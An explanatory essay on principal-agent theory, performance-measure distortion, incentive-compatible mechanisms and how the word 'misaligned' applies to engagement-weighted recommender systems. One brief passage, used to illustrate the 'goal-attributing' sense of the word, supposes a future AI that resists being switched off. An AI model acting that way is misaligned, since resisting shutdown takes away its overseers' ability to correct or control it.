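# "Misaligned incentives" in economics, and how far talk of misaligned recommender systems inherits the phrase

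## The parties, the rules and two meanings of "misaligned"

Economists call incentives misaligned when an arrangement between people, such as a contract, performance measure, rule or institution, rewards someone for something other than what the arrangement is meant to achieve. The phrase appears in writing on pay, insurance, medicine and finance. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have also called software misaligned, including recommender systems, the programs that choose and order the posts, videos or products a person sees. The word does not always mean the same thing in economics and artificial intelligence, and the difference is easiest to see in a case without software.

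A car owner takes a rattling car to a repairer who earns a fee for each part he replaces. The rattle comes from a loose clamp. Tightening it takes ten minutes and earns the repairer nothing, while fitting a new exhaust section also stops the noise and earns him a fee. The owner wants a quiet car for as little money as possible, but knows nothing about exhausts and will thank the repairer either way. The incentives are misaligned because the fee favours replacing the part. This is true before the repairer opens the bonnet, and it remains true if he is scrupulous and tightens the clamp. The fee has no goals of its own.

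It is hard to say how much harm such fees do in real garages. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Department of Transportation estimate, taken second-hand from papers from the 1990s, that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary. The estimate covers unnecessary repairs of every cause, including honest misdiagnosis. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a doctor's relative. That comparison is more informative because it compares patients who can check the advice with patients who can't, though doctors' families may simply be healthier.

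### Principals, agents and what the principal can't see

The car owner is the *principal*, who delegates a task and whose aims define success. The repairer is the *agent*, who acts for her and has interests of his own. (This sense of "agent" is unrelated to "AI agents", programs that carry out tasks.) In a 1973 article, Stephen Ross called agency one of the oldest and most common forms of social interaction and wrote that essentially all contracts, such as those between employer and employee, contain elements of it.

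The number of parts replaced is the *performance measure*, the observable quantity on which the reward depends. Principals use such measures because they cannot see what they care about. The popular background to the 2016 economics Nobel Prize describes employment contracts in which the employer cannot watch what the employee does and has only an imperfect measure of how well he does it.

In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) splits what the principal can't see into two kinds. *Hidden action* is conduct she cannot observe, typically effort. It causes trouble only if the result depends partly on luck, since otherwise she could infer the conduct from the result. *Hidden information* is knowledge the agent has and she lacks, so she may see exactly what he does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. The repairer's care in looking for the cause of the rattle is hidden action.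 His knowledge that the old exhaust was sound is hidden information, even if he fits the new one in front of her.

Shah (2014), in *The Principal–Agent Problem in Finance*, names two ingredients of the agency problem, conflicting incentives and private information. Both must be present to produce the loss that economists mean by the term. The car owner could leave the repair to the repairer if he wanted what she wants. Even if he didn't, she could write a contract that paid him properly for tightening the clamp when the clamp was at fault, provided she knew what he knows. Formal agency theory works out the best contract available when their interests conflict and she lacks his information.

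The widest term is *mechanism*, which means any set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Leonid Hurwicz, Eric S. Maskin and Roger B. Myerson* (2007) presents the theory of designing mechanisms as one framework for markets, firms and many other institutions. So what an economist calls misaligned may be much broader than one person's pay.

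A claim that incentives are misaligned is incomplete unless it names the principal, the party whose aims they fail. Suppose the repairer works for a garage that pays him a commission and takes a margin on every part. The commission serves the garage owner's aims and is misaligned only with the customer's. There is also some choice in who counts as the principal. Arrow treats a careless driver as the agent and the person he hits as the principal, while admitting that this may seem an odd use of language, since the victim never asked the driver to do anything.

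### A recommender in its simplest form

Someone opens a video app. Software first narrows an enormous stock of videos to a few hundred candidates. A statistical model, fitted to records of past behaviour, then estimates for each candidate the chance that this viewer will respond in each of several ways: like it, comment on it, share it, watch it to the end. The program multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by their totals. In symbols, the score of candidate $c$ is

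$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(c)$$

where $p_j(c)$ is the predicted chance of response $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight on that response.

Changing the weights can change which video ranks first, even when the viewer and the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, video A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while video B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If a like and a comment both count 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment counts 5 instead, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, so B ranks first.

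Large platforms run something fairly close to this. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same weighted sum for Instagram's feed, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the likelihood of each action, such as lingering on a post or commenting on it. Weights combine the predictions into a score, and some further business rules adjust the ranked list. The social network X's documentation for its published feed code (2026) lists fifteen predicted responses. Blocking, muting and reporting an author carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower. The documentation leaves out the values of the weights, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* points out, so an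 outsider can learn the form of the formula but not how much each response counts.

Such a system learns to make predictions, but people either set the weights themselves or pick the targets for an automatic search that sets them. Chen and colleagues report that Instagram's search tunes the weights against a few company-wide metrics. The scoring rule is "a formula, not a learned function", and engineers can add or remove a term within hours.

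Several groups have different stakes in a recommender system. The owner wants revenue and users who come back. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), explains that these aims don't enter the formula directly because nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects next year's revenue. Platforms can immediately record whether the person responded, so they use counts of such responses, known as engagement metrics, as a substitute. Engineers build the models and are answerable for the metrics. Users spend their time, and creators make the posts and want an audience. On many platforms, advertisers pay for all of it. A separate paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute concludes that companies tune feeds to session length and return visits because these represent attention they can sell, so the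 feeds serve advertisers first and users second. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, add people who never open the app but are affected by it.

Any of these groups could be the principal, so "the feed is misaligned" leaves out even more than "the repairer's fee is misaligned."

### The structural sense and the goal-attributing sense

When applied to the fee, "misaligned" has what can be called its *structural sense*, which describes an arrangement by what it rewards. Its *goal-attributing sense* describes a system as having goals of its own that the speaker considers wrong. A person who says that a future AI might be misaligned and resist being switched off is using the word in this second sense. Resistance to changing a price list would come from the people who profit from it, not from the list itself.

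Readers can't tell from the vocabulary of alignment alone which sense a writer has in mind. Stray and colleagues describe alignment as ensuring that AI systems carry out the intentions of their designers and users, even though nobody can specify the correct action for every case. A system could fail to do this because it has a goal of its own, or because it has no goals and a badly chosen weight. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use "value alignment" for a method in which a language model labels the values that posts express, and the posts are then ranked with weights that amplify some values and dampen others. The method adjusts a formula, and would make sense even to someone who thought the formula had no goals.

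Three questions sort such claims out:

1. What does the speaker call misaligned?
2. What fact would make the claim true?
3. What change would repair it?

Someone who calls the repairer's incentives misaligned is judging his fee per part against the car owner's aims. The claim is true if, for some jobs, the repair that serves her best pays him less than another that she couldn't tell apart from it. A flat charge for diagnosis and labour would remove the reward for fitting needless parts, though it might well reward hurrying.

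Critics of social media often write sentences like "The video feed is misaligned, because it keeps people watching things they later wish they had skipped." The three questions split this into at least three different claims.

Calling a recommender misaligned may be a claim about how the company earns its money. The claim is true if an hour of viewing that the viewer regrets brings in at least as much money as an hour the viewer was glad of. Fixing this would require changing the company's source of income. A subscription is the obvious candidate, but it might not work, because subscription services depend on keeping their customers and, as Stray and colleagues note, current recommenders handle long-term outcomes poorly.

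The critic may instead mean that the metric is misaligned. Watch time counts an hour the viewer regrets the same as an hour the viewer is glad to have spent. One could test this claim by asking viewers afterwards how they feel about the time and comparing their answers with the minutes watched. The fix would be a different measure or different weights, and platforms have made such changes without changing how they earn money. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to watch time because lurid thumbnails had become so common. Facebook at one point counted a reshare as thirty times a like. In 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan suspects that this change also failed to work as intended, since comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract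 comments, but he grants that the leaked documents are inconclusive.

The claims about the company and the metric can both be true, in which case a fix to the metric may not last. Facebook trained a model to demote posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world". According to Narayanan, the first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, but people also opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version.

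Finally, the critic may mean that the system itself is trying to keep people watching. This is a different kind of claim, because it is true only if the software pursues long viewing as a goal in itself, by any available means, perhaps including some that nobody wrote into the score. If so, changing one weight might not be enough, and a fix would have to address whatever gave the system that goal.

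For the simple recommender, this last claim has little support. LinkedIn's model, for instance, is trained by a procedure that penalises wrong predictions of what a member will do. Correctly predicting that she will scroll past a post counts as a success, as does correctly predicting a like, so that training doesn't push the model towards posts that hold her attention. The preference for engagement enters afterwards, when the program weights the predictions and sorts the posts. This argument wouldn't apply to software that learned from the long-run effects of its own choices.

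### What the structural sense still needs

The structural sense of "misaligned" still requires someone whose aims the incentives can fail to match, and someone who responds to rewards. Arrow builds both into the theory at the start, where the principal and the agent each make the best decisions they can within their constraints. In this sense, only the arrangement that connects the two has no aims.

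If a machine replaced the repairer and swapped the exhaust every 50,000 miles, doubling the fee per part would not change what the machine did. It might replace far too many exhausts, but the fee would give it no incentive, good or bad. The fee would still give an incentive to whoever sets the schedule and collects the money.

The simple recommender resembles that machine in one respect. If the price of advertising doubles overnight, the ranking stays the same until a person, or a tuning process that a person set up, changes the weights. The formula isn't paid, but it gives publishers an audience, which they want, and they respond to it. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer on a practice at Fox News of deliberately posting divisive material because it drew comments. The economists' phrase applies to that case in its ordinary sense. The publisher is the agent, and the principal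 is a platform that had announced it wanted "meaningful social interactions". The predicted comment is the performance measure, and the recommender serves as the price list.

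## Contracts and performance measures

*The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973), the article that began the field, describes what later writers call alignment, but it calls the idea "similarity" and never uses the words "aligned" or "misaligned". It discusses the need to motivate the agent through a fee schedule, which sets his payment for each possible result. A fee schedule meets the similarity condition if it gives the agent the same attitude to risky results as the principal, so that he always chooses the act she most wants. Even if he is far more timid than she is by temperament, the fee can make him choose as she would, because it also determines how much of each risk he carries.

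Mitnick (2006), in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, is an interested party in the history he tells, since he claims to have founded the subject independently of Ross while a doctoral student at the same university. By his account, Ross treated agency as a problem of pay, while Mitnick treated it as something that institutions form around, because perfecting an agent's behaviour is rarely worthwhile. He objects to the habit of crediting the whole theory to Jensen and Meckling, whose influential 1976 article he describes as an application to the firm. Looking back at the formal work, he gives as a typical question whether some fee schedule would "align the agent and principal", though Ross had asked much the same question without using the word "align".

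Mitnick also recalls a conversation, probably in June 1973, about what Ross called the "ice cream cone problem", in which an agent has to pick what the principal wants without knowing her preferences. Ross thought this essentially insoluble unless the agent learned more about them. Even an agent who wants only to please the principal can fail her, so the problem is not one of incentives.

Other economists used different words. Harris and Raviv (1979) credit earlier work on insurance with introducing "a divergence in incentives". Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention the easy case in which the two parties "share the same objective". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses "alignment" as a technical term for how well a performance measure tracks what the principal values, not how well the agent's wishes match the principal's.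 Blonz (2018) uses the full phrase in the title *The Welfare Costs of Misaligned Incentives*, and Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, apply "misaligned" to managers.

These texts are not enough to establish when the vocabulary changed, since business writers may have talked of aligning people long before theorists did. In them, economists call several different things aligned or misaligned: two parties, the incentives between them, a measure, and the agent himself.

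### The principal's problem

The problem itself has kept its form while the words changed. The principal chooses a contract $w$, which fixes the agent's pay for anything she might observe, and an action $a$ that she would like him to take. She wants the expected value of the result $y$, minus his pay, to be as large as possible:

$$\max_{w,\,a}\; E\,[\,y - w(x)\mid a\,]$$

Here $x$ stands for whatever she can observe and write into a contract. Two conditions limit her choice. The *incentive constraint* requires that the agent do at least as well for himself by taking action $a$ as by taking any other action $a'$:

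$$E[u(w(x))\mid a]-c(a)\;\ge\;E[u(w(x))\mid a']-c(a')\quad\text{for every } a'$$

where $u$ is the agent's valuation of money and $c$ is what the action costs him in effort. The *participation constraint* requires that he do at least as well under the contract as he would by turning it down, which is worth $\bar u$ to him:

$$E[u(w(x))\mid a]-c(a)\;\ge\;\bar u$$

Suppose the car owner plans on the repairer tightening the clamp. If she pays him per part, her plan violates the incentive constraint, because he earns more by fitting an exhaust. A token sum for the whole job would violate the participation constraint, because he would turn the job down. Ross's version of the problem contains both constraints. He adds that a principal who could watch the agent would tell him what to do, and the incentive constraint would no longer apply.

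In the classic textbook case the contract can at least depend on the result itself. Gibbons writes the result as effort plus luck, and the agent's pay as a salary plus a share $b$ of the result. The best share is

$$b^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

where $r$ measures the agent's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the luck, and $c''$ is the rate at which further effort becomes more burdensome. If the product $r\sigma^2c''$ equals 1, the agent should keep half of what he produces. If he doesn't mind risk at all, $b^*$ is 1. He then keeps everything and pays the principal a fixed sum, in effect buying the business from her, and the agency problem disappears even though he still dislikes effort and she still wants more of it. So a conflict of interest need not cost the principal anything, provided that she can pay for the thing she actually wants.

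### Refrigerators in southern California

Economists have found it hard to measure the cost of the conflict between principal and agent because nobody sees what the agent does, which is also why the conflict arises. Blonz found an exception in a programme that replaced old refrigerators in low-income Californian homes free of charge.

The electricity company Southern California Edison hired 22 contracting firms to replace old refrigerators. A household qualified if its oldest working refrigerator dated from 1992 or earlier. This cutoff was chosen because federal efficiency standards tightened in 1993, so replacing an older refrigerator was expected to save much more electricity. A contractor visited the home and reported the refrigerator's year of manufacture from the serial plate inside it. A firm earned $25 for fitting five efficient light bulbs in any home that qualified for a major upgrade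 and $224 for replacing the refrigerator. Auditors checked that the new refrigerator had arrived, but by then the old one was gone and nobody could check its age.

The contractors' reports show how they used this freedom. In about 180,000 assessments between January 2009 and September 2012, they reported some 12,000 refrigerators from 1992 and only about 4,000 from 1993. In October 2012, the programme moved the cutoff to 1998. That month the cluster of reports at 1992 disappeared and a new one appeared at 1998, with almost 6,000 refrigerators against about 3,000 from 1999. Chance differences in who enrolled would not easily explain that shift. Blonz also considers whether households could have produced the pattern by enrolling when they learned that they qualified. The programme had not advertised the cutoff, and a rush of newly eligible households should have raised reports for every year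 from 1993 to 1998, but only those for 1998 jumped.

Blonz estimates that 13.8% of enrolled households qualified, but contractors passed 27.3%, so about half the replacements broke the rules. Eleven firms did both the assessment and the replacement, and stood to gain $123 on average from a false report. They misreported 19% of households. The other eleven only assessed homes, stood to gain $25, and misreported 7.8%. Because these were different firms, something besides pay may explain part of the gap. The first group's gain was about five times as large, but its misreporting rate was only about two and a half times as high. Blonz's model allows for this by including contractors' distaste for lying and fear of discovery, which together grow with the share of homes they lie about.

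To estimate the cost of the false reports, Blonz sorted replacements into qualified and unqualified using the model numbers contractors had recorded, then compared each household's monthly electricity use before and after. In the working paper, qualified replacements saved 73 kilowatt-hours a month and unqualified ones saved 38. He estimates a net gain of $60 from each qualified replacement and a net loss of $106 from each unqualified one. The published article, Blonz (2023), *The Costs of Misaligned Incentives*, keeps both dollar figures but reports that unqualified replacements saved 30% less electricity than qualified ones, whereas in the working paper they saved about half as much. The evidence for the size of the energy loss is therefore weaker than the evidence that contractors misreported.

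The household had no reason to complain, since it got a free new refrigerator. The incentives were misaligned with the aims of the programme, which Californians paid for through a charge on their electricity. Blonz treats the electricity company as the principal and notes that the state regulator shares that role.

Blonz proposes having one firm assess the home and another replace the refrigerator. The assessor would then have less to gain from misreporting the refrigerator's age, even if contractors were no more honest than before. Coordinating two firms costs more than using one, but Blonz calculates that a single contract for both jobs would have to save $95 per replacement to justify the extra misreporting.

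### Paying for one task among several

Edison's contract rewarded contractors for replacing refrigerators, and they replaced a great many. Steven Kerr gave this pattern its best-known name in a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons quotes the two main causes Kerr identified, a "fascination with an 'objective' criterion" and an "overemphasis on highly visible behaviors". He adds more recent cases, one of them very similar to the example of the repairer and the exhaust. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on the repairs customers authorised. The mechanics talked customers into needless work, California officials prepared to close the shops, and Sears dropped the pay plan in 1992.

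Gibbons admits he is embarrassed that the classic model "cannot even express Kerr's title". In that model, the principal pays for $y$, and $y$ is everything she cares about apart from wages, so she cannot reward A while hoping for B.

Paying for measured output sometimes works well. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a firm that fitted car windscreens, where output rose after the firm replaced salaries with a payment per windscreen. Unlike most jobs, though, this one was narrow and easy to inspect.

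Holmstrom and Milgrom give the agent several tasks and ask what happens when the principal can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear speech, and said that a fixed salary would be better. The model shows when the opponents are right. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured teaching is

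$$b_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills and $B_2$ the value of a little more teaching of higher-order thinking, which no test captures. The fraction, built from the teacher's effort costs, is the amount of untested teaching that he gives up for each extra unit of tested teaching. If both kinds are worth 1 and an extra unit of drill displaces half a unit of the other, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is zero. It rises above 1 if practice at one kind of teaching makes the other easier. The formula assumes that teachers will do some of the untested teaching without a bonus. If they wouldn't, lowering the bonus would protect nothing.

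A starker result concerns a builder who remodels a house. He can give his time to finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, or to care over details, which she can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless to her without some care, that the builder finds an hour of either equally burdensome, and that he is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. With a fixed fee, he has no reason to prefer either use of those hours, so he divides them as she asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put every hour into punctuality and none into care, which makes the job worthless to her. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk and the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

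This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, since few builders would abandon all care for a penny's bonus. But the argument points the same way under milder assumptions, and it explains why so many contracts contain so few incentives, which had puzzled economists. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to hamburger chains. The owner of a franchised restaurant pays at most 10% of sales to the chain and keeps the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it. A large bonus on this month's sales would draw the salaried manager's attention away from that value, in which he has no stake. They also cite research on electronics firms, in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would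 employ its own sales staff rather than use independent representatives. Both findings fit the model, though neither was a test of it.

When tasks can be separated, the principal can also give the measurable ones to one person with a strong bonus and the unmeasurable ones to another on a salary.

### The angle between a measure and an aim

The builder's bonus does harm by drawing his time from one task to another. Even when tasks don't compete for time, a performance measure can reward the wrong mix of them, which economists call *distortion*. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes a performance measure by two quantities, its distortion and the risk it imposes. Gibbons sets out a simple version of the model without risk.

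The agent chooses the levels of two actions, $a=(a_1,a_2)$. Their value to the principal is $f\cdot a = f_1a_1+f_2a_2$, where $f$ is how much a unit of each action is worth to her. The performance measure is $g\cdot a = g_1a_1+g_2a_2$, where $g$ is how much a unit of each action changes the measure. Effort costs the agent $\tfrac12|a|^2=\tfrac12(a_1^2+a_2^2)$, and his pay is a salary $s$ plus a bonus rate $b$ times the measure.

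The agent maximises $s + b\,g\cdot a-\tfrac12|a|^2$. An extra unit of action 1 earns him $bg_1$ and costs him $a_1$, so he stops where the two are equal, and likewise for action 2. This gives $a=bg$, which is the incentive constraint again. The whole difficulty is that changing the bonus rate $b$ changes the size of his action but not its direction, which depends only on the measure.

Substituting his choice into value minus effort cost gives the surplus that the two of them have to share:

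$$S(b)= b\,(f\cdot g)-\tfrac12 b^2|g|^2$$

This is largest at

$$b^*=\frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}=\frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. At that rate the surplus is $\tfrac12|f|^2\cos^2\theta$. If the principal could dictate the actions, she would choose $a=f$, and the surplus would be $\tfrac12|f|^2$. So the best bonus on a measure at angle $\theta$ secures a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the best conceivable surplus, provided that the cosine is positive. If the cosine is negative, the measure rises when the agent destroys value, and the best non-negative bonus is zero.

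In a hypothetical example, a salesman's action 1 is finding customers and his action 2 is being candid about what the product can't do. Each unit of either action is worth 1 to his employer, who wants her customers to return, so $f=(1,1)$. For both actions, zero is the level he would choose without a bonus. Negative candour means misleading people, which also takes some effort.

| Measure $g$ | Bonus rate $b$ | Actions $a$ | Value | Effort cost | Surplus | Share of the best possible |
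|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | 1 | $(1,\,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| $(1,\,0)$ | 1 | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| $(1,\,-0.5)$ | 0.4 | $(0.4,\,-0.2)$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| $(1,\,-0.5)$ | 1 | $(1,\,-0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 | below zero |

When candour has no effect on the number of sales, the measure is $(1,0)$. The salesman works hard at finding customers but is no more candid than before, and the arrangement yields half the possible surplus. When candour loses sales, the measure is $(1,-0.5)$, and the angle widens from 45 degrees to about 72. The employer should then cut the bonus rate to 0.4, and even so she gets only a tenth of the possible surplus. If she keeps the rate at 1, which was right for the other measure, the salesman misleads enough customers to push the surplus below zero. Any rate above 0.8 leaves her worse off than paying no bonus. She bears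 the loss because the participation constraint obliges her to compensate him for his effort. Gibbons reports a real case. Salespeople at the credit-report firm Dun & Bradstreet earned commission only if a customer took a bigger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the firm faced lawsuits claiming that its salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them bigger subscriptions.

The lengths of the vectors matter much less than the angle. Doubling every entry of $g$ halves the best bonus rate and leaves the surplus unchanged, just as counting viewing time in seconds instead of minutes would change only the rate per unit. Gibbons calls the part of the formula that depends on the lengths "scaling" and the cosine "alignment".

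He also uses the model to show that a measure can correlate closely with value and still be a poor basis for bonuses. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but a manager whose bonus depends on earnings can still neglect everything that pays off later. The correlation comes from events outside the manager's control, while the angle depends only on how the manager's actions affect each number.

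If the agent is risk-averse, the best bonus rate becomes $f\cdot g/(|g|^2+r\sigma^2)$, with $r$ and $\sigma^2$ as in the classic model, except that $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the luck in the measure. A principal may then prefer a distorted measure to an undistorted one. Suppose she can base pay on a noisy measure that rewards both actions in the right proportion, $g=(1,1)$, or on a noiseless one that misses the second action, $g=(1,0)$. The noisy measure yields a share $2/(2+r\sigma^2)$ of the best possible surplus and the narrow one yields half, so the narrow one is better when $r\sigma^2$ exceeds 2. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) notes that in practice a firm may judge its chief executive on accounting numbers instead of the share price to spare him risk, and that this often leads to short-sighted decisions.

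The two actions need not be different tasks. George Baker's earlier paper, from 1992, concerns an agent who knows more than the principal about the circumstances and puts his effort into the wrong ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that their model covers this case if each entry of the effort vector stands for what the agent does in one set of circumstances. For example, a contractor who replaces refrigerators whatever their age always does the same task, but it is worth doing in some homes and wasteful in others.

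The angle $\theta$ does not depend on the agent's character, just as the repairer's fee did not depend on his scruples. If the employer replaced her salesman with someone who valued her results exactly as she did, he would choose $a=f$ without any bonus, but the angle between the sales count and her aims would still be 72 degrees.

### Hiring someone who disagrees

Much of the economic literature on motivation recommends some version of appointing people who share the principal's aims and relying less on bonuses. Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue, however, that a principal with lopsided performance measures can do better by appointing someone who disagrees with her.

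In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, a manager divides a fixed resource between profits, which are easy to measure, and the company's effect on society or the environment ("impact"), which is hard to measure. The manager knows more than the owner about how productive each purpose currently is. The owner wants him to act on that knowledge, so she pays him bonuses on both measures. Left alone, he would put a share $\alpha$ of the resource into profits, while the owner's starting point is $a^*$. Each loses something when the split departs from their starting point. The model calls the two aligned when $\alpha=a^*$ and the manager misaligned otherwise.

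A strong bonus on profits is worth having, because measured profits carry real information. A strong bonus on impact would only teach him to improve the ratings. But a strong bonus on one side and a weak one on the other tilt his decisions towards profits on average, even if he began in perfect agreement with the owner. Weakening the profit bonus would correct the tilt at the price of making him less responsive to what he knows. The owner can instead appoint a manager who leans towards impact by temperament and let the lean cancel the tilt. When all the uncertain quantities in the model have a standard deviation of 1, her ideal manager has

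$$\alpha = a^* + \frac{\rho_2-\rho_1}{3c+k}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations between measured and true performance on profits and impact, and $c$ and $k$ set how costly it is for the manager and the owner to depart from their starting points.

Suppose $c=k=1$, the correlations are 0.9 for profits and 0.1 for impact, and the owner's starting point is an even split. If she hires a manager who agrees with her, the best bonus rates are about 0.32 on profits and 0.18 on impact, and he puts 63% of the resource into profits on average. Her ideal manager leans towards impact and would put 30% into profits if left alone. She pays him 0.35 on profits and 0.15 on impact, and he ends up at an even split on average. His two bonus rates are further apart than the agreeing manager's, and the result is closer to what she wanted. The improvement is modest. Compared with hiring an agreeing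 manager on a plain salary, joint surplus is 0.152 higher with an agreeing manager on bonuses and 0.165 higher with her ideal manager on bonuses.

Disagreement between owner and manager is useful only if several conditions hold. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that the owner should choose a manager who shares her preferences if the manager has no relevant private knowledge, if the performance measures are pure noise, or if they reveal performance perfectly. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, develop nearly the same model and find that past a certain point a more biased manager creates less value, because his choices stray too far from the owner's.

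Both papers are theoretical, and the facts they try to explain have other explanations. Many companies profess a social purpose and tie their executives' pay almost entirely to the share price. Critics call this window dressing. In the model, such a company may be pursuing its purpose by appointing an executive who cares about it, with the financial bonus there to keep him from taking it too far. Pay data alone can't distinguish these explanations, since an insincere company would also pay for profits. Researchers would need to know what the executives cared about before they took the job.

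The February paper calls these managers "misaligned" and the August one calls them "biased". Both words describe what a person wants. Nobody disputes that managers want things, so the usage needs no defence. It also isn't a criticism, because an owner in the example would be worse off if she replaced her misaligned manager with one who agreed with her.

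## Incentive compatibility, from auctions to recommendation

An owner who hires a manager writes a contract for one person. An auctioneer or a tax authority sets rules for many people, each of whom knows something the rule-maker doesn't. The economist Leonid Hurwicz asked which rules would achieve a given social goal when the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who look after their own interests. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains that in 1960 he described mechanisms as games in which participants send messages, and that this let economists compare markets with any other institution someone might invent.

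Hurwicz added incentives in 1972. The scientific background that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) published with his Nobel Prize contrasts this with Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, which left incentives out. Members of a team know different things but want the same result, so none of them has a reason to lie. Hurwicz's participants may well have one. A mechanism that asks people what they know is *incentive compatible* if each of them does best by answering truthfully:

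$$u_i\big(g(\theta_i, r_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(g(r_i, r_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for every } r_i \text{ and } r_{-i}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is what participant $i$ privately knows, such as how much she values a painting, $r_i$ is anything else she might report, and $r_{-i}$ is everyone else's reports. The rule $g$ turns the reports into an outcome, and $u_i$ is what that outcome is worth to her. The condition is the incentive constraint from contract theory, with a report in place of an action. A weaker version requires only that reporting the truth be best for her on average, given what she believes about the others and assuming they are truthful too.

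### Two bidders

Suppose a woman and a man bid for a painting in sealed envelopes. She values it at 100 and he values it at 80. The highest bidder wins, paying their own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If he bids 80, her profit depends on her bid as follows.

| Her bid | Profit, first-price | Profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −20 | 20 |
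| 100 (the truth) | 0 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 81 | 19 | 20 |
| 79 | 0 | 0 |

The bidder who values the painting at 100 gains nothing by bidding truthfully in the first-price auction, so she should bid less than 100. In the second-price auction, bidding truthfully earns her 20, and no other bid does better, because her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. The other bidder can't gain by lying either, because to win he would have to bid more than 100, and he would then pay 100 for a painting he values at 80.

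In practice she doesn't know his bid and has to guess how far below 100 to bid. If each of them thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each does best by bidding half of what the painting is worth to them. She bids 50, he bids 40, and the painting still goes to the person who values it more. So a mechanism that isn't incentive compatible can still produce a good outcome.

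As with the repairer's fee, the judgment applies to the rules, not the bidders. The rules reflect only the designer's purpose, which may not be generous. If the seller adds a minimum price of 90 to the second-price auction, the higher bidder pays 90 instead of 80, and the auction is still incentive compatible. But if the bidders had valued the painting at 85 and 80, it would have stayed with a seller who had no use for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that those who choose an institution will probably choose one that suits their own interests, and that this may not be the efficient one.

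### What truthful mechanisms can and can't do

The *revelation principle* spares a designer from checking the endless possible mechanisms one by one. Any outcome that people reach in equilibrium under some mechanism, where each does the best he can given what the others do, can also be reached under a direct mechanism, which asks people for their private information and makes truthful answers an equilibrium. In a first-price auction, for example, suppose the auctioneer asks each bidder for his true value and bids half of the answer on his behalf. If bidding half was already his best strategy, he has no reason to lie, so everyone tells the truth and the outcome is the same as before.

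Several economists found versions of this principle independently in the late 1970s, building on earlier work by Allan Gibbard. One of them, Roger Myerson, argues in his lecture on the Nobel Prize website (2018) that incentive constraints limit what an economy can do, as resource constraints do. People won't share private information, or work hard when nobody is watching, unless they have a reason to, just as nobody can hand out more grain than there is.

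The principle is a tool for finding out what is possible, and direct mechanisms needn't resemble real institutions. It also assumes that the designer follows the rules, but an auctioneer who knows that a bidder values the painting at 100 would be tempted to invent a rival bid of 99. And it guarantees only that truthful reporting is *an* equilibrium. The same mechanism may have worse ones. Double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, tend to have some equilibria with very little trade. In 1977 Eric Maskin worked out when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one.

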